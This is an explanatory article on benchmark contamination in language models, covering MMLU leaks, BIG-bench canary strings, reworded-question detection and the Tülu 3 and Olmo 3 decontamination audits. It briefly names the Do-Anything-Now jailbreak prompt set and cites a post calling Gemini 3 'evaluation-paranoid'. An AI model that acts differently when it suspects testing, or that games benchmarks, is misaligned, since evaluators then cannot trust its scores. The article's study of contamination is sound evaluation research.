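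Such practice already helped in 2020. UnifiedQA, a T5 model tuned on earlier question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU with 11 billion parameters, compared with 43.9% for a GPT-3 model sixteen times as large. Even a 60-million-parameter UnifiedQA scored 29.3%, while a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 did hardly better than guessing. UnifiedQA's performance depended partly on small details of format, and it lost several points when its prompts lacked the end-of-text marker.

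Hendrycks and colleagues also looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorized the questions. A model usually assigns high probability to text it has memorized, so they checked whether GPT-3 scored higher in subjects whose questions it assigned higher probability. It tended to score lower in those subjects, with a correlation of −0.43 when the prompt had no worked examples and −0.56 when it did. The check used averages for whole subjects, so it could have missed a few hundred memorized questions. A better reason to expect little memorization is that most of the source documents print questions and answers on separate pages, so a web crawl could easily pick up a question without its answer.

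### Leaked questions

A team at the French research institute Inria deliberately trained a model on benchmark test questions to find out how far this could raise its scores. The model was one variant in a family of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, described in *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025). In the last stage of training, the team mixed ordinary data with test questions from a range of benchmarks, including copies with the answer options reordered. With larger amounts of test data, the model trained on the questions several hundred times.

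With five worked examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on test questions scored 64.9% on MMLU, compared with 52.0% for the version trained without them. The 24-billion-parameter model scored 79.8% with test questions and 52.2% without. These gains are large, but smaller than one might expect after hundreds of passes over the answers. The contaminated 8-billion-parameter model did no better than Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65.3% in the same comparison. The team suggests that the ordinary data in the mix keeps the model from memorizing the test completely. When test questions made up more than 75% of the mix, the model did memorize them, but its scores collapsed if a prompt's formatting differed even slightly from the training text.

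Some of the improvement carried over to other tests, so copied exam questions evidently also work as practice for other exams. On CareQA, a medical exam that the team had left out of the mix, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 39.4% to 55.2% when test questions from other benchmarks made up 8% of the data. Raising the share to 50% gave no further gain.

Few developers would train a model this way by accident, so Godey and colleagues also measured how many MMLU questions appear in ordinary training data. They searched the data of two generations of OLMo for the exact text of each question and found about 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in OLMo 2's. The search counts phrases that could turn up anywhere, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and misses copies with different formatting. But some leaks are real. One educational website had posted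 much of the electrical engineering section with answers and explanations, and its pages are in a web dataset that OLMo 2's developers used.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model had the same gap before any deliberate contamination, and Llama 3.1 8B had a larger one, 8.4 points. If the copies in OLMo 2's data had caused its gap, that gap should have been larger than the other models'. The matched questions may be easier, or they may be so common on the web that every model was trained on them.

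The filters that developers use to pick good web text may explain the rise from 1% to 24%. The Gaperon team hid 35 benchmark questions, 15 of them from MMLU, among 99,965 web documents and used four filters to rank all the documents by quality. The filter behind OLMo 2's web data put every MMLU question in the top 5%. Its developers had trained it to recognize text similar to OpenHermes 2.5, an instruction-tuning dataset, and to popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, so it probably favours short questions with direct answers. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, a leaked question that passes the filter becomes about 20 times as common in the data. Training a filter on an instruction collection can therefore increase contamination even if the collection contains no test questions.

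Estimates for other models depend on what the auditors count. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Llama 2's developers that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports web searches for 513 MMLU questions, which found 13.8% of them together with the correct answer. This shows that the questions are online, where the students originally found them, but not that any model trained on them.

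Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds three to five points to MMLU accuracy. They calculated this by multiplying reported accuracy by the contamination rate and a constant of 0.4, rather than measuring it. In their more direct test, with 100 reworded questions, accuracy fell by an average of 5 points across six models, although GPT-4o's rose by 9. That average deserves little weight, because DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original wording. This is barely above guessing and suggests a fault in the scoring.

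### Why removing the copies changed little

DCLM-Baseline was the best-performing web dataset in a data-selection competition called DataComp-LM. Its developers tested whether leaked questions had raised their scores. They looked for pages that contained the last sentence of an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on what remained. It scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 51.8% for a model trained on the unedited data. Exact copies evidently hadn't inflated the score, though the search would have missed reworded questions and also deleted some harmless text.

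This is compatible with Gaperon's gain of 28 points, because Gaperon was trained on test questions far more heavily. Suppose that 24% of MMLU's test questions each appear once, at 100 tokens apiece, in 5 trillion tokens of pretraining data. They take up about 340,000 tokens, or one token in every 15 million. The model trains on each question once, perhaps without its answer, and then on trillions of tokens about other things. In the last stage of Gaperon's training, test questions with their answers made up a large share of 100 billion tokens, and each question was repeated many times.

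Repetition probably matters more than timing. Godey and colleagues inserted test questions late in training and didn't see complete memorization, but they point to another project in which early insertion seems to have led to it. So a clean result like DCLM-Baseline's applies to rare copies in a huge corpus, and is no reason to ignore the same questions in an instruction collection of a few hundred thousand examples that a developer trains on for several passes.

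The removal experiment deleted copied questions but also left in place the filter's bias toward questions and answers. It therefore could not show whether practice on that kind of text raised DCLM-Baseline's MMLU score.

### Reworded questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from rewritten questions that a search for matching text would miss. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each MMLU test question without changing its meaning, then ran an overlap search. If the search still found a match, the model reworded the question again. They also changed details that cause accidental matches, such as the way large numbers are written.

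They then trained Llama 2 models on the reworded test for 16 passes. In one version they reworded both the questions and the answer options, and in another they reworded only the questions. They repeated both versions with Chinese translations. The table gives accuracy on the original English test.

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.3 | 54.8 |
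| English, question and options reworded | 82.0 | 85.9 |
| English, only the question reworded | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| Chinese, question and options translated | 74.3 | 80.9 |
| Chinese, only the question translated | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| The original test questions | 100 | 100 |

The 13-billion-parameter model gained 31 points from training on fully reworded questions and 45 from training on the originals, so rewording preserved about two-thirds of the gain. The untrained models had five worked examples in the prompt and the trained ones had none, so the comparison if anything understates the gain. The high scores with unchanged options suggest that the models learned to recognize the set of options and pick the right one. That can't explain the 85.9% score, because the options in that test were reworded too.

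The team then tested several ways of finding the reworded items. For each of three MMLU subjects, they built 200 pairs of questions, half pairing an original with its reworded version and half pairing unrelated questions. A search for shared runs of ten words found none of the reworded items, but the team had rewritten the questions until an overlap search no longer caught them. Someone who rewords a question without trying to evade detection might well leave ten words in a row unchanged, and the search would then find it.

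An embedding search converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so it can match texts with different wording. It worked well on reworded English questions, with F1 scores of 0.985 in abstract algebra and sociology and 0.805 in US history, but it mostly missed the Chinese translations unless the team used a multilingual version. It also needs a similarity threshold, and no single threshold suits every subject. Abstract algebra questions resemble each other so closely that a low threshold flags many unrelated pairs, but a high one misses reworded sociology questions.

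Yang and colleagues propose using an embedding search to find the training items most similar to each test question, then using GPT-4 to check whether any of them is a reworded version of it. This method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 in all three subjects, in English and in Chinese.

When they ran it on the chain-of-thought part of Flan 2022, it flagged 76 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions. One asks what type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich, and the Flan item asks the same thing after a short passage about the sandwich that mentions corned beef. This can happen without any copying, because two groups of people writing questions about common knowledge will sometimes ask the same thing.

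The 76 questions are too few to matter much for the comparisons between collections. If Flan's chain-of-thought data taught a model the answers to all of them, and the model would otherwise have got every one wrong, its MMLU score would rise by 0.5 points. Leaving that data out of Flan 2022 lowered the zero-shot MMLU score of a 3-billion-parameter T5 by 2.8 points, so most of the difference must have another cause. But the chain-of-thought data is less than 2% of Flan, and we can't infer from it how many reworded questions the rest contains.

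Data written by a teacher model can be more contaminated. Code-Alpaca, which is part of the first Tülu mixture, contains reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval (12.8%). A model asked for simple programming exercises will produce the obvious ones, and HumanEval includes some of the same exercises.

### Practice on the format

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked how much of the apparent progress between model generations comes from practice. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, when developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted this formula to the scores:

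$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of pretraining computation, and $r$ is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at $r$ below the threshold $c_e$ and rises above it with the logarithm of computation at a rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The team estimated $C$ as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore counts as using roughly as much computation as a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion.

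The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then trained every model on the same practice data and tested it again. For MMLU they used three passes through the auxiliary split, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from other datasets. Many older models rose from chance accuracy to well above it, while the newer ones improved much less, and the lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

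Next, the researchers recreated the gap using only older models. They gave practice to one copy of each model and none to the other, and got a difference much like the one between older and newer models. The difference disappeared when they gave both copies more practice. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because newer models could have reached the same scores in another way.

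Comparing question formats gives better evidence. MMLU's usual prompt lists lettered options, and the model answers with a letter. In a cloze test, the prompt omits the options, and the evaluator checks which one the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. A model may assign "carbon dioxide" a much higher probability than "oxygen" when asked which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, but still fail to choose B when "carbon dioxide" is option B. Small models often choose A whatever the options are. The table shows how the newer models' lead depended on the format.

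| Test | Newer models' lead | Lead after equal practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, lettered options | 7 points | Not significant |
| MMLU, cloze | Not significant | – |
| ARC and HellaSwag, cloze (their usual form) | Not significant | – |
| ARC and HellaSwag, lettered options | Roughly as large as on MMLU | Not significant |

The results fit an improved ability to answer lettered questions much better than memorization of leaked MMLU questions. If newer models had memorized the questions, they should probably have kept their lead when the format changed, and they should not have gained one on ARC and HellaSwag just because the options had letters. Equal practice on other exams wouldn't have erased memorized answers either. The results also suggest that practice explains much of the 13-point MMLU gain that the smallest LLaMA model got from Tülu's mixture.

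Giving the models equal practice also changed their ranking. On MMLU, a model moved 4.8 places on average and up to 16. Before this practice, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at every level of compute, and Pythia, whose training data probably contains few exam-style questions, did no better than guessing at any size. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve.

Practice on the format also lowered the apparent scale at which models start to do better than guessing. Among older models, this was about the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After 64,000 practice questions, it was the scale of the 410-million-parameter version. The ability had seemed to appear suddenly in large models partly because small ones could not use the answer format.

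### Practice in data that nobody built from benchmarks

A developer can't avoid this problem just by leaving out collections like Flan. Alpaca and Vicuna are LLaMA models tuned on the output of OpenAI's models. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) searched both models' training data for examples of 16 classification tasks, looking for typical instructions and then reading the matches by hand. The table lists every case in which they found at least one example, with the change in score from LLaMA, averaged over prompts with and without worked examples.

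| Model | Dataset | Examples found | Change in score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | RTE (inference) | 33 | +10.6 |
| Vicuna | WNLI (inference) | 33 | +7.7 |
| Vicuna | QNLI (inference) | 28 | +10.0 |
| Vicuna | FOMC (central bank statements) | 1 | −5.4 |
| Alpaca | SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | +14.6 |
| Alpaca | NewsMet (metaphors in headlines) | 4 | +7.2 |

Scores rose in all five cases where Li and Flanigan found more than one example, but in only 4 of the 18 where they found none. This is suggestive, but the three Vicuna tasks are all forms of inference, so they're closer to one observation than three. The largest gain, 24.2% for Alpaca, was also on a dataset with no examples. None of these tasks is part of MMLU, but the counts show that practice on academic tasks can get into data that nobody assembled from benchmarks.

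### Equal practice as a remedy

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practice as cheating and compare it to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organizers let everyone train that way instead of banning it. The equivalent for language models is to train every model on the same task data before comparing them.

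Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend making equal practice before testing a default part of benchmarking. Tests meant to measure similar skills often rank the same models differently, and equal practice brings the rankings closer together. The main drawback is that each test needs suitable training data, which may be expensive or may not exist. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set. This version made rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics tests, much more consistent.

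The argument for equal practice is convincing when the purpose is to compare models. A score obtained after extra training is less useful to a buyer who wants to know how a model performs as released, because the released model won't have had that training. Equal practice also doesn't correct for leaked answers, because a model that has memorized half the test will still have memorized it afterwards. Developers therefore need to search their training data for test questions as well.

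An option that takes less compute is to run MMLU as a cloze test, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prefer for measuring knowledge. Its results are smoother and more predictable as models grow. But the test is scored on a fixed set of continuations, so it poorly suits models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

### What has replaced MMLU

By 2025, MMLU scores left little room to distinguish good models. In the Gaperon team's comparison of instruction-tuned models, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 81.9%, not far below the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts. The leading closed models are much stronger than this Qwen3 model. A difference of a point or two between such models could as easily come from wrong answer keys, leaked questions or the wording of the prompt as from a difference in knowledge.

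Hugging Face dropped MMLU from the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard in favour of harder tests, including MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and the most difficult problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. Harder questions allow strong models' scores to differ more, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on the test task still affected scores on the five tests on the new leaderboard.

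Other replacements try to prevent leaks. MMLU-CF rebuilds MMLU with strict checks for contamination. Reddy M and Karmakar report that models score lower on it and rank differently. Yang and colleagues recommend new questions for every round of testing, as in a programming contest. This keeps the questions out of earlier training data but makes it hard to compare scores between rounds.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the questions in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. When a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token, and it can write an answer from them without seeing the text again. Ordinary training needs the text itself, so benchmark developers could release only the stored numbers and the reference answers. Each model stores different numbers, so evaluators would have to translate them between models, and the proposal relies on methods that researchers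 developed for related problems. It also assumes that nobody can easily reconstruct the questions from the numbers.

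## BIG-bench: a marker meant to keep test files out of training

BIG-bench is a public test whose tasks each contain a canary string, a unique marker meant to keep them out of training data. Anyone who assembles training data can search for the string and leave out whatever contains it. This works only if the string stays with the questions and model developers look for it. In 2023, OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data, and several newer models can reproduce the string.

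### How the benchmark came together

BIG-bench is short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark. Teams from OpenAI, Google and many other institutions contributed its tasks. Kearns writes that human experts attempted all of them to check that the problems were sound and to give a human score for comparison. But some tasks must have lacked a human score, because the researchers who selected BIG-Bench Hard dropped those without one.

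According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they also dropped tasks with more than three subtasks and tasks with fewer than 103 examples. The 23 tasks they kept still differ a lot in the score a model can get by guessing. Kearns lists several with two answer options, where guessing scores 50%, and an object-counting task with 19 options, where it scores about 5%.

### What the canary string can do

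BIG-bench's canary is a GUID, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes. Programmers use GUIDs when they need a label that nobody else will produce by accident. A GUID has 32 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values, so a model that guessed every digit at random would get the whole string right with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right)^{32} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

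A model that recites the string therefore can't have guessed it. Developers can search for the string before training to filter out files that contain it. After training, anyone can ask the model for the string, even without access to the training data.

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that developers have to know about the marker and filter out files that contain it, and that it can't stop a developer who wants to train on the test. The filter can also fail when developers are trying to keep the test out.

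### How the marker gets lost

The marker belongs to the task file, whereas a training pair comes from a single question in that file. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a copy of a BIG-bench task called "abstract narrative understanding". Its records have separate fields for an index, the input text, the accepted answers and the answer options. Suppose a developer converts a task like this into instructions. Here is what happens to an invented question:

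| Stage | Text | Marker present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task file | The marker, a description of the task and a list of questions | Yes |
| One record | Input: "Mia put the key in the drawer. Tom moved it to the shelf. Where is the key?" Target: "On the shelf" | No |
| Template | Read the story and answer the question. {input} → {target} | No |
| Training pair | Read the story and answer the question. Mia put the key in the drawer. Tom moved it to the shelf. Where is the key? → On the shelf | No |

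A template copies only the fields it names. Even if every record had a field for the marker, the training pair would not contain it, because the template doesn't name that field. A search for the marker then finds nothing, and people who merge the collection into a larger one get no warning that the question came from a test.

TensorFlow's copy also labels 2,400 of the task's 3,000 questions "train", so a developer who trusts the label could train on test questions, as with the GSM8K conversion. The catalogue lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets people publish modified copies, so a converted version without the marker can be legal.

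Testing a closed model can also leak the test. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, advise evaluators to treat any question they send to a closed model as compromised unless the company guarantees not to train on it. Evaluators normally send only the formatted question, so if the company trains on users' prompts, the question enters the training data without its marker.

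The marker does not help filter out copies of data that were public before BIG-bench existed. Jacovi and colleagues count BIG-bench among the large benchmarks that collect existing test sets. One of its tasks, for example, is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles from 2019 (unrelated to the ARC science questions in Flan). Adding the marker to BIG-bench's copy did not add it to the copies already online.

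P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions also consist largely of older datasets, so either could share a source with a BIG-bench task without anyone having copied from BIG-bench. To find such overlaps, an auditor would have to trace each of the 204 tasks to its source, check whether the collection uses the same source, and compare the questions, since two datasets can draw on different parts of one source. This matters for results such as T0's on BIG-bench, because a search for the canary in P3 could find nothing even if P3 and BIG-bench shared questions.

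### What OpenAI found in GPT-4's data

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) that portions of BIG-bench had got into the training data by mistake. It found them while checking for contamination and left the benchmark out of its reported results. This is the best evidence of a BIG-bench leak, because OpenAI could search the data and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing mistake.

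The footnote doesn't give the number of questions or explain how they got into the training data. Jacovi and colleagues describe the benchmark as compromised "to an extent that prevented its usage entirely", a stronger claim than OpenAI's. A developer might drop a whole benchmark because most of it has leaked, or because separating the clean tasks from the rest isn't worth the effort.

Later tests of GPT-4's base model fit OpenAI's account. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short summary of someone else's experiment, reports that the model could reproduce the canary. The model also recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks: the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, simple arithmetic, a set of social bias measures, and a task called "Convince Me". The summary concludes that models do well on benchmarks because they trained on the test data.

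That goes too far. Recalling a task's code is much better evidence of a leak than reciting the canary, since the code is part of the test, but it doesn't show how much the leak raised any score. If a program generates new sums each time it runs, a model that has memorized the program still has to do the sums. The model may have learned the material in the visual puzzles from a copy outside BIG-bench.

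The leak may also affect collections of GPT-4's answers, such as OpenOrca. Jacovi and colleagues propose that a model trained on another model's output should count as contaminated with everything that contaminated its teacher. This is a reasonable precaution, but the risk depends on what the teacher wrote. OpenOrca's questions come from Flan, so a BIG-bench question could get into OpenOrca only if it was already in Flan or appeared in one of GPT-4's answers. The risk is probably greater when the teacher also writes the exercises, as the overlap between Code-Alpaca and HumanEval suggests.

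### What it means when a model recites the canary

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that reproduce the string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The largest Llama 3.1 model can reproduce it too. The person who tested Llama started with a chat site that looked up the answer on the web, which proves nothing about training, so they had to switch to another interface.

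If a model recites the string without web access and without seeing it in the prompt, the string was in its training data. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* also infers that Google probably trained on a broad range of benchmark data. But other benchmarks have built the string into their own markers, and people have put it in blog posts about AI evaluation, partly so that developers would filter out the posts too. A model could learn the string from these posts without seeing a single BIG-bench question, so reciting it doesn't establish that the model trained on test files.

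A model that can't reproduce the marker string may still have trained on the test. It may have seen the questions only in templated form, without the marker. A random string is also hard to memorize, so a model that saw a marked file once or twice might be unable to reproduce any of the string.

In Gemini's case there is a known reason why the string was in the data. Dave Orr confirmed that Google doesn't filter by canary and searches for the contents of the tests instead. The two methods catch different things:

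| Text in the raw data | Search for the canary | Search for known test questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original BIG-bench file | Finds it | Finds it |
| Blog post with the canary but no test questions | Finds it | Misses it |
| BIG-bench question in a template | Misses it | Finds it if the wording survives |
| Marked file from a benchmark the developer has never heard of | Finds it | Misses it |

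*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* considers Google's method weaker because it could miss benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude, and discussions of a test question that don't repeat its wording. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's filter is stronger, because it catches quoted questions whether or not the page has a canary. The commenter's argument is better for instruction data, since templates remove the marker and usually keep the question. But searching for a fixed string takes very little work, so there is little reason not to do both, as *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* recommends.

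Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain because Anthropic's public statements often imply that the company does filter by canary. Some copies may have passed the filter because a web page broke the string across lines or changed its punctuation, but this is a guess.

### Encrypting the test instead

Jacovi and colleagues suggest that benchmark developers put test files in a password-protected archive and publish the password next to it, so that model developers don't have to filter anything. A person can open the archive in seconds, but a web crawler gets only encrypted text. The proposal is meant to prevent accidental training on the test files, not deliberate cheating.

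Encryption has the same weakness as the canary, because someone can decrypt the file, convert it and upload the result in plain text. Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend a licence that forbids distributing adapted versions. Such a licence would have ruled out collections such as P3, which consist of adapted versions of other people's datasets. They also ask dataset sites not to display test questions in their online viewers.

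### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard because BIG-Bench Hard had become too easy and most other reasoning tests covered only mathematics and programming. They did not give contamination as a reason. They replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill, such as keeping track of objects through a long text or learning a new rule from examples. According to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid* (2026), every task has 200 problems except one, which has 120, for a total of 4,520.

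Researchers report the results in two ways. The micro average is the percentage of all problems that a model solves. The harmonic mean is an average over tasks that a few bad results pull down sharply:

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{a_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{a_n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $a_i$ is the accuracy on task $i$. A model that scores 80% on one task and 2% on another has an ordinary average of 41% and a harmonic mean of 3.9%. In practice researchers use an adjusted version, because a single score of zero would make the original formula useless. Llama 3.3 70B solved 20.3% of the problems on a single attempt, but its harmonic mean was 8.7%, so the two kinds of score can't be compared.

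Answer format still affects scores on this test. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS scored 19.1%, about the same as Llama 3.3, but the scoring program couldn't find an answer in 58.3% of GPT-OSS's outputs, compared with 4.3% of Llama's. Among the outputs with an answer, GPT-OSS was right about 46% of the time and Llama about 21%. This gap may overstate GPT-OSS's advantage, since the missing answers may have been to harder problems, but the overall scores show no advantage at all.

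The highest score comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July. These are micro averages, in percent:

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4, 2.3 billion | 21.9 |
| Gemma 4, 4.5 billion | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion (3.8 billion active at a time) | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 74.4 |

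Leaked questions are unlikely to explain most of this gain. Google DeepMind filtered benchmark material out of the pretraining data. That data also ends in January 2025, a month before Kazemi and colleagues released the test. The instruction-tuning data could be more recent, but the score rose just as steeply on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with new problems, from 20.8% for Gemma 3 to 89.2% for the largest Gemma 4. Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before answering, which probably accounts for much of the improvement on both tests.

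Gemma 4's largest model ranked only 43rd in June 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Stronger models probably score well above 74% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, so the benchmark may soon need replacing too.

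## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: searching open training data for test items

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check it for test questions. The Allen Institute for AI does publish its data. Before training Tülu 3, a family of instruction-tuned models from 2024, its researchers searched public instruction datasets for test items and listed the worst overlaps. An outside team later searched the training data for the institute's Olmo 3 and found word-for word copies of about half the items in one test, along with many reworded items that the usual filters miss.

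### Counting shared runs of words

Most filters look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Here is an invented test question with two training questions:

| | Text | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Maria has 14 apples and gives half of them to her brother before lunch. How many apples does she have left? | 7 |
| Training question A | Maria has 30 apples and gives half of them to her brother before lunch. How many apples does she have left? | 15 |
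| Training question B | After handing 7 of her 14 apples to her brother, what number of apples remains with Maria? | 7 |

If each word counts as one token and punctuation is ignored, the test question and question A share their last 18 words, which contain 11 different 8-grams. Question B shares at most three words in a row with the test question ("to her brother"), so they have no 8-gram in common. A search for 8-grams therefore finds question A, which has a different answer, and misses question B, which is the same problem.

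Short n-grams produce false matches because thousands of unrelated exam questions share stock phrases. Longer n-grams avoid this but miss more edited copies. Even 8-grams miss a copied problem if every run of eight words contains a number and someone has changed all the numbers.

The alternative is an embedding search, which turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and compares the directions of two vectors $a$ and $b$:

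$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Question B would probably score high against the test question, but so might any other problem about sharing fruit.

### What the Tülu 3 team found in public datasets

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried both methods for *Tülu 3* and chose 8-gram matching. With the other method, they had trouble telling real paraphrases from questions of the same kind, whereas the 8-gram search caught mathematics problems that differed from test items only in their numbers. They compared only the prompts because models often rewrite the answers.

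Their procedure counts a word in a test question as matched if it lies in an 8-gram that the question shares with a particular training prompt. If more than half of the test question's words match the same prompt, it counts the two as overlapping. In the example above, question A matches 18 of the test question's 21 words, or 86%. A shared stock phrase of eight words is enough to flag a 15-word question but not a 17-word one.

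The second threshold applies to whole datasets. The team treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the items in any test. They dropped every dataset contaminated with a test they had set aside until development was over. If the contamination involved a test they used during development, they dropped the dataset if the model performed about as well without it, and otherwise deleted only the matching examples. The 2% rule is fairly lenient for a large test, since a dataset could contain 280 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions and remain unchanged.

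These are some of the largest overlaps. The last column gives the share of the test's items that have a match in the dataset.

| Dataset | Material | Test | Overlap (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot conversations | Do-Anything-Now (attempts to get round a model's safety training) | 90.3 |
| | | AlpacaEval | 46.5 |
| | | HumanEval | 17.7 |
| | | MMLU | 10.3 |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | Programming exercises | HumanEval | 70.7 |
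| WildChat (GPT-4 part) | Chatbot conversations | Do-Anything-Now | 54.0 |
| Daring-Anteater | Instructions, partly with precise constraints | MATH | 30.7 |
| ShareGPT | Chatbot conversations | AlpacaEval | 19.2 |
| | | TruthfulQA | 19.1 |
| NuminaMath-TIR | Mathematics problems | MATH | 18.2 |

Chat logs can contain test items even though nobody built them from benchmarks. People paste test questions into chatbots, and Lambert and colleagues warn that logs of real use are likely to overlap with existing tests. An overlap doesn't show which text came first. For example, people had already been using the Do-Anything-Now prompts on chatbots, so the test and the logs may both record the same popular prompts.

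Flan doesn't appear on the list, and the team did not have to clean the about 90,000 Flan prompts in Tülu 3. This suggests that a collection built from benchmarks doesn't necessarily leak more of these particular tests than a chat log does, although the prompts are a small sample of Flan and the check can't detect reworded questions.

A small part of a dataset can cover most of a test. Removing the overlap with HumanEval took out only 3.5% of Evol CodeAlpaca, but that was about 3,900 examples, an average of more than 30 for each of the 116 HumanEval problems with a match. NuminaMath-TIR lost 11.3% of its examples.

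Test prompts can also enter through preference training, after instruction tuning, where a developer who checks only the instruction data would miss them. UltraFeedback, a preference-training dataset in which the Tülu 2 team had found TruthfulQA prompts, draws on several other datasets, including part of Flan and some of the ShareGPT conversations. For Tülu 3, the team used a cleaned version with 41,635 prompts, all for preference training.

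Average scores fell slightly after the team's rounds of decontamination. The deleted items may have been inflating the scores, or the model may only have lost some useful training data.

The search for shared 8-grams doesn't catch training data written to teach what a test measures, and it isn't meant to. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 30,000 new instructions covering the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, such as a word limit. Leaving out these and the other data generated in the same way lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 72.8% to 53.6%, yet such data need not share an 8-gram with the test. The team also wrote a variant, IFEval-OOD, and kept it among the tests they did not look at during development.

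### Half of a test in Olmo 3's data

Olmo 3's developers used a two-phase tool that first looks for 13-grams shared between the training data and the test items, then runs further checks only where it finds one. This makes it practical to search trillions of tokens, but a reworded question that shares no 13-gram with the original never reaches the second phase.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data used to turn the Olmo 3 base model into its Instruct version, plus a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They expected to find reworded items, but they also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in the reinforcement learning dataset. Among puzzles with grids of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%.

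Olmo 3's developers had reported ZebraLogic scores, and they have since fixed the error. A search for 13-grams should catch verbatim puzzles, so perhaps nobody had used the tool to check that dataset against ZebraLogic. The model's score rose from 18% after instruction tuning to 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the preference data, so the first, larger rise must have another cause. They attribute the last 4.5 points to the leaked puzzles. That is likely, but the effect of the leak is hard to separate from the general benefit of reinforcement learning.

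### Reworded items, and how many there are

The team searched for semantic duplicates of problems from two programming tests, MBPP and the CodeForces contest problems. For each problem, they took the 100 most similar items from each of five training datasets and had a Gemini model judge whether any was a duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs the first had flagged. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of CodeForces problems.

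High similarity alone would not have reliably identified duplicates. Almost no pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were. This supports the Tülu 3 team's complaint about embeddings.

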